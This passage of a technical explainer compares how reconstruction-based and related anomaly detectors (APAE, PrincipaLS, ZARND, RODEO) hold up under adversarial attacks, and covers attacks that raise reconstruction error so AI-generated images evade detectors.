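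An AUROC below 50% means that the attack has reversed the ranking, so anomalies usually score as more normal than normal images. The defender can't fix this by reversing the scores, because that would misrank unaltered images. But a two-sided test, in which both normal and anomalous images are altered, overstates the danger from an intruder who can't alter other people's data.

ZARND, which has no decoder, passes an image through a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and sums the distances from the image's features to those of the nearest normal images. With ordinary pre-trained features, this score had an AUROC of 93.9% on clean CIFAR-10 images and 0.0% under PGD. With features from an adversarially trained network, the figures were 89.7% and 62.4%. ZARND needs no anomalies or attack samples for the new task, but training the robust network it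 borrows required adversarial samples.

In the same tests, with each pixel changed by at most 4/255 of its range, APAE's AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell from 55.2% to 2.2% and PrincipaLS's from 57.7% to 33.2%. Both were close to guessing before the attack. On MNIST, PrincipaLS fell only from 97.3% to 83.1%, while APAE fell from 92.5% to 34.7%. These tests differed from APAE's original ones, in which Goodge and colleagues used sensor readings and altered only the anomalies.

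The RODEO tests used a larger limit of 8/255 on small images, with 1,000 PGD steps instead of 100 and ten random starting points instead of one. Mirzaei and colleagues warn that some defences score lower in these tests than in the original papers, because the RODEO tests allowed larger changes and attacked both kinds of image. PrincipaLS scored fairly close to its designers' own two-sided results, with 60.8% compared with 61.3% on Fashion-MNIST and 23.6% compared with 24.6% on CIFAR-10.

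Both papers used the same limit of 2/255 on five sets of larger images, so their results there can be compared. The extra PGD steps and starting points lowered PrincipaLS's scores by at most one percentage point. Switching from PGD to AutoAttack lowered them much more, from 15–34% to 9–18% in the ZARND tests.

### RODEO's generated outliers

RODEO trains on artificial anomalies but makes them very differently from the earlier methods. It starts with the name of the normal class, such as "screw", and finds related words ("nail") and descriptions of damage ("broken screw"). An image generator then adds noise to a normal picture and removes it while steering the result towards one of these words or descriptions. A filter discards pictures that still look too much like the normal class.

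RODEO then trains a classifier to separate normal images from generated ones, adding adversarial perturbations to both. The anomaly score is the classifier's output for the generated class, so RODEO doesn't use reconstruction error either.

Mirzaei and colleagues argue that training anomalies should be close to the normal data. In a simple version of their argument, normal data follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and real anomalies have a mean of 4 and the same spread. The attacker can move any point by 1. If the training anomalies also centre on 4, the classifier's boundary is at 2, and the attacker can hide about 16% of real anomalies. If they centre on 6, the boundary moves to 3, and the attacker can hide half of the real anomalies. The training anomalies also need variety, because real ones may lie in a different direction.

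The table gives the AUROC in per cent. The last three columns show results under PGD with 1,000 steps.

| Dataset | RODEO, no attack | RODEO | PrincipaLS | APAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87.4 | 70.2 | 23.6 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 79.6 | 62.1 | 15.3 | 0.0 |
| MNIST | 99.4 | 94.6 | 76.4 | 21.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 95.6 | 87.2 | 60.8 | 9.7 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 78.6 | 33.8 | 30.3 | 16.5 |
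| MVTec AD (manufactured parts) | 61.5 | 14.9 | 24.0 | 3.9 |
| Head-CT (haemorrhages) | 87.3 | 68.6 | 26.8 | 6.4 |
| Brain MRI | 76.3 | 68.4 | 32.9 | 9.1 |
| Tumour detection | 89.0 | 67.0 | 24.4 | 15.0 |
| Covid-19 (chest scans) | 79.6 | 58.3 | 15.1 | 9.8 |
| ImageNet-30 | 86.1 | 73.5 | 18.7 | 12.8 |

RODEO did much better than the two autoencoder defences on most datasets, and its scores under AutoAttack were similar to those under PGD. But it scored well below chance on SVHN and MVTec AD, and did worse than PrincipaLS on MVTec AD. Anomalies in MVTec AD are often small defects such as scratches, which pictures of "a broken screw" may not resemble closely enough. Even without an attack, RODEO scored only 61.5% on MVTec AD.

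The source of the training anomalies mattered more on some datasets than on others. Using ordinary ImageNet photographs instead of generated images barely changed the result on CIFAR-10, where the AUROC under attack was 69.3%. On the head scans, it cut the AUROC from 68.6% to 1.3%. Random noise was a poor substitute on all six datasets, averaging 7.1% compared with 65.6% for RODEO's generated images.

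RODEO's training doesn't use the anomalies in the test, so these results measure transfer to unfamiliar anomalies. They are weaker evidence about unfamiliar attacks, because RODEO trained against PGD with a limit on how much any pixel could change, and the main tests use the same kind of limit. An attacker who changed a few pixels by a large amount, as Erba and colleagues did with sensors, would exceed that limit.

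### Pushing the error up instead of down

Some attackers want a high reconstruction error because it can help an AI-generated image pass as real. Many image generators produce a picture by decoding a latent code with an autoencoder, which usually reconstructs the generator's own pictures better than real photographs. Several detectors therefore treat a low error as a sign that an image is AI-generated.

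In *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (August 2026), Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer raised the reconstruction error of generated images until they passed as real. They tested three detectors on 300 images from three generators and 100 real photographs, altering only the generated images. Changing each pixel by at most 3/255 or 4/255 was generally enough to reduce the AUROC to 50% or less.

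The attack didn't depend on the details of any one detector. All three detectors failed on the same altered images because each relies on the same difference in reconstruction error. Images altered to mislead one generator's autoencoder usually also misled detectors that used a different autoencoder. Light JPEG compression weakened the attack slightly, but heavier compression didn't stop it.

Demchenko and colleagues compared an attack that moves the latent code with one that increases the reconstruction error directly. The direct attack worked better but left more visible changes. One detector, RDD, has an optional second score that measures how well the generator can remove noise from the image's latent code. On 100 Midjourney images, this score was almost useless for lightly altered images but improved as the alterations grew, because the alterations pushed the images away from what the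 generator had learned. Including the score weakened the attacks, especially the one on the latent code.

Error-maximising training would probably make this problem worse, because this attacker wants perturbed inputs to reconstruct badly.

### When a larger gap helps and when it hides the gradient

When a low error means "normal", a larger gap helps if attackers must then make a larger change to evade detection. Lowering k2 from 0.8 to 0 had this effect in the toy model.

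A gap can also help when it comes from features that the attacker can't change. Suppose the anomaly is (0, 3, 3), the threshold is 1, and the attacker controls only the third feature. With k2 at 0.8 and k3 at 0, the error is about 3.06, but the attacker can reduce it to 0.6, below the threshold, by setting the third feature to 0. With k2 also at 0, the error never falls below 3, however well the attacker knows the defence.

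In other cases the gap only keeps the attack from finding a change that would work. Suppose the toy detector's error equals the distance from the first axis up to 1.5, then jumps to 10 and stays there. The anomaly (0, 3, 0) now has an error of 10 instead of 3. The error is flat around it, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. PGD fails at any budget, even though a move of 2 still hides the anomaly, as before. An attacker can find that move by testing inputs without using gradients, or by taking gradients from a substitute autoencoder whose error isn't flat.

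Error-maximising training could create such regions in a network whose outputs are limited to between 0 and 1. Once training has pushed an output close to 0 or 1, small changes to the input hardly affect it. An attacker who follows the remaining gradient then moves the input towards the decoder's wrong output, which may be far from normal data. A white-box attack could then fail even though a small change in another direction would succeed.

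A larger gap in reconstruction error between normal inputs and obvious attacks also doesn't help detect attacks that look normal. According to *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2026), USAD, a detector that uses adversarial training, can still have trouble detecting false sensor readings that stay within two standard deviations of normal data.
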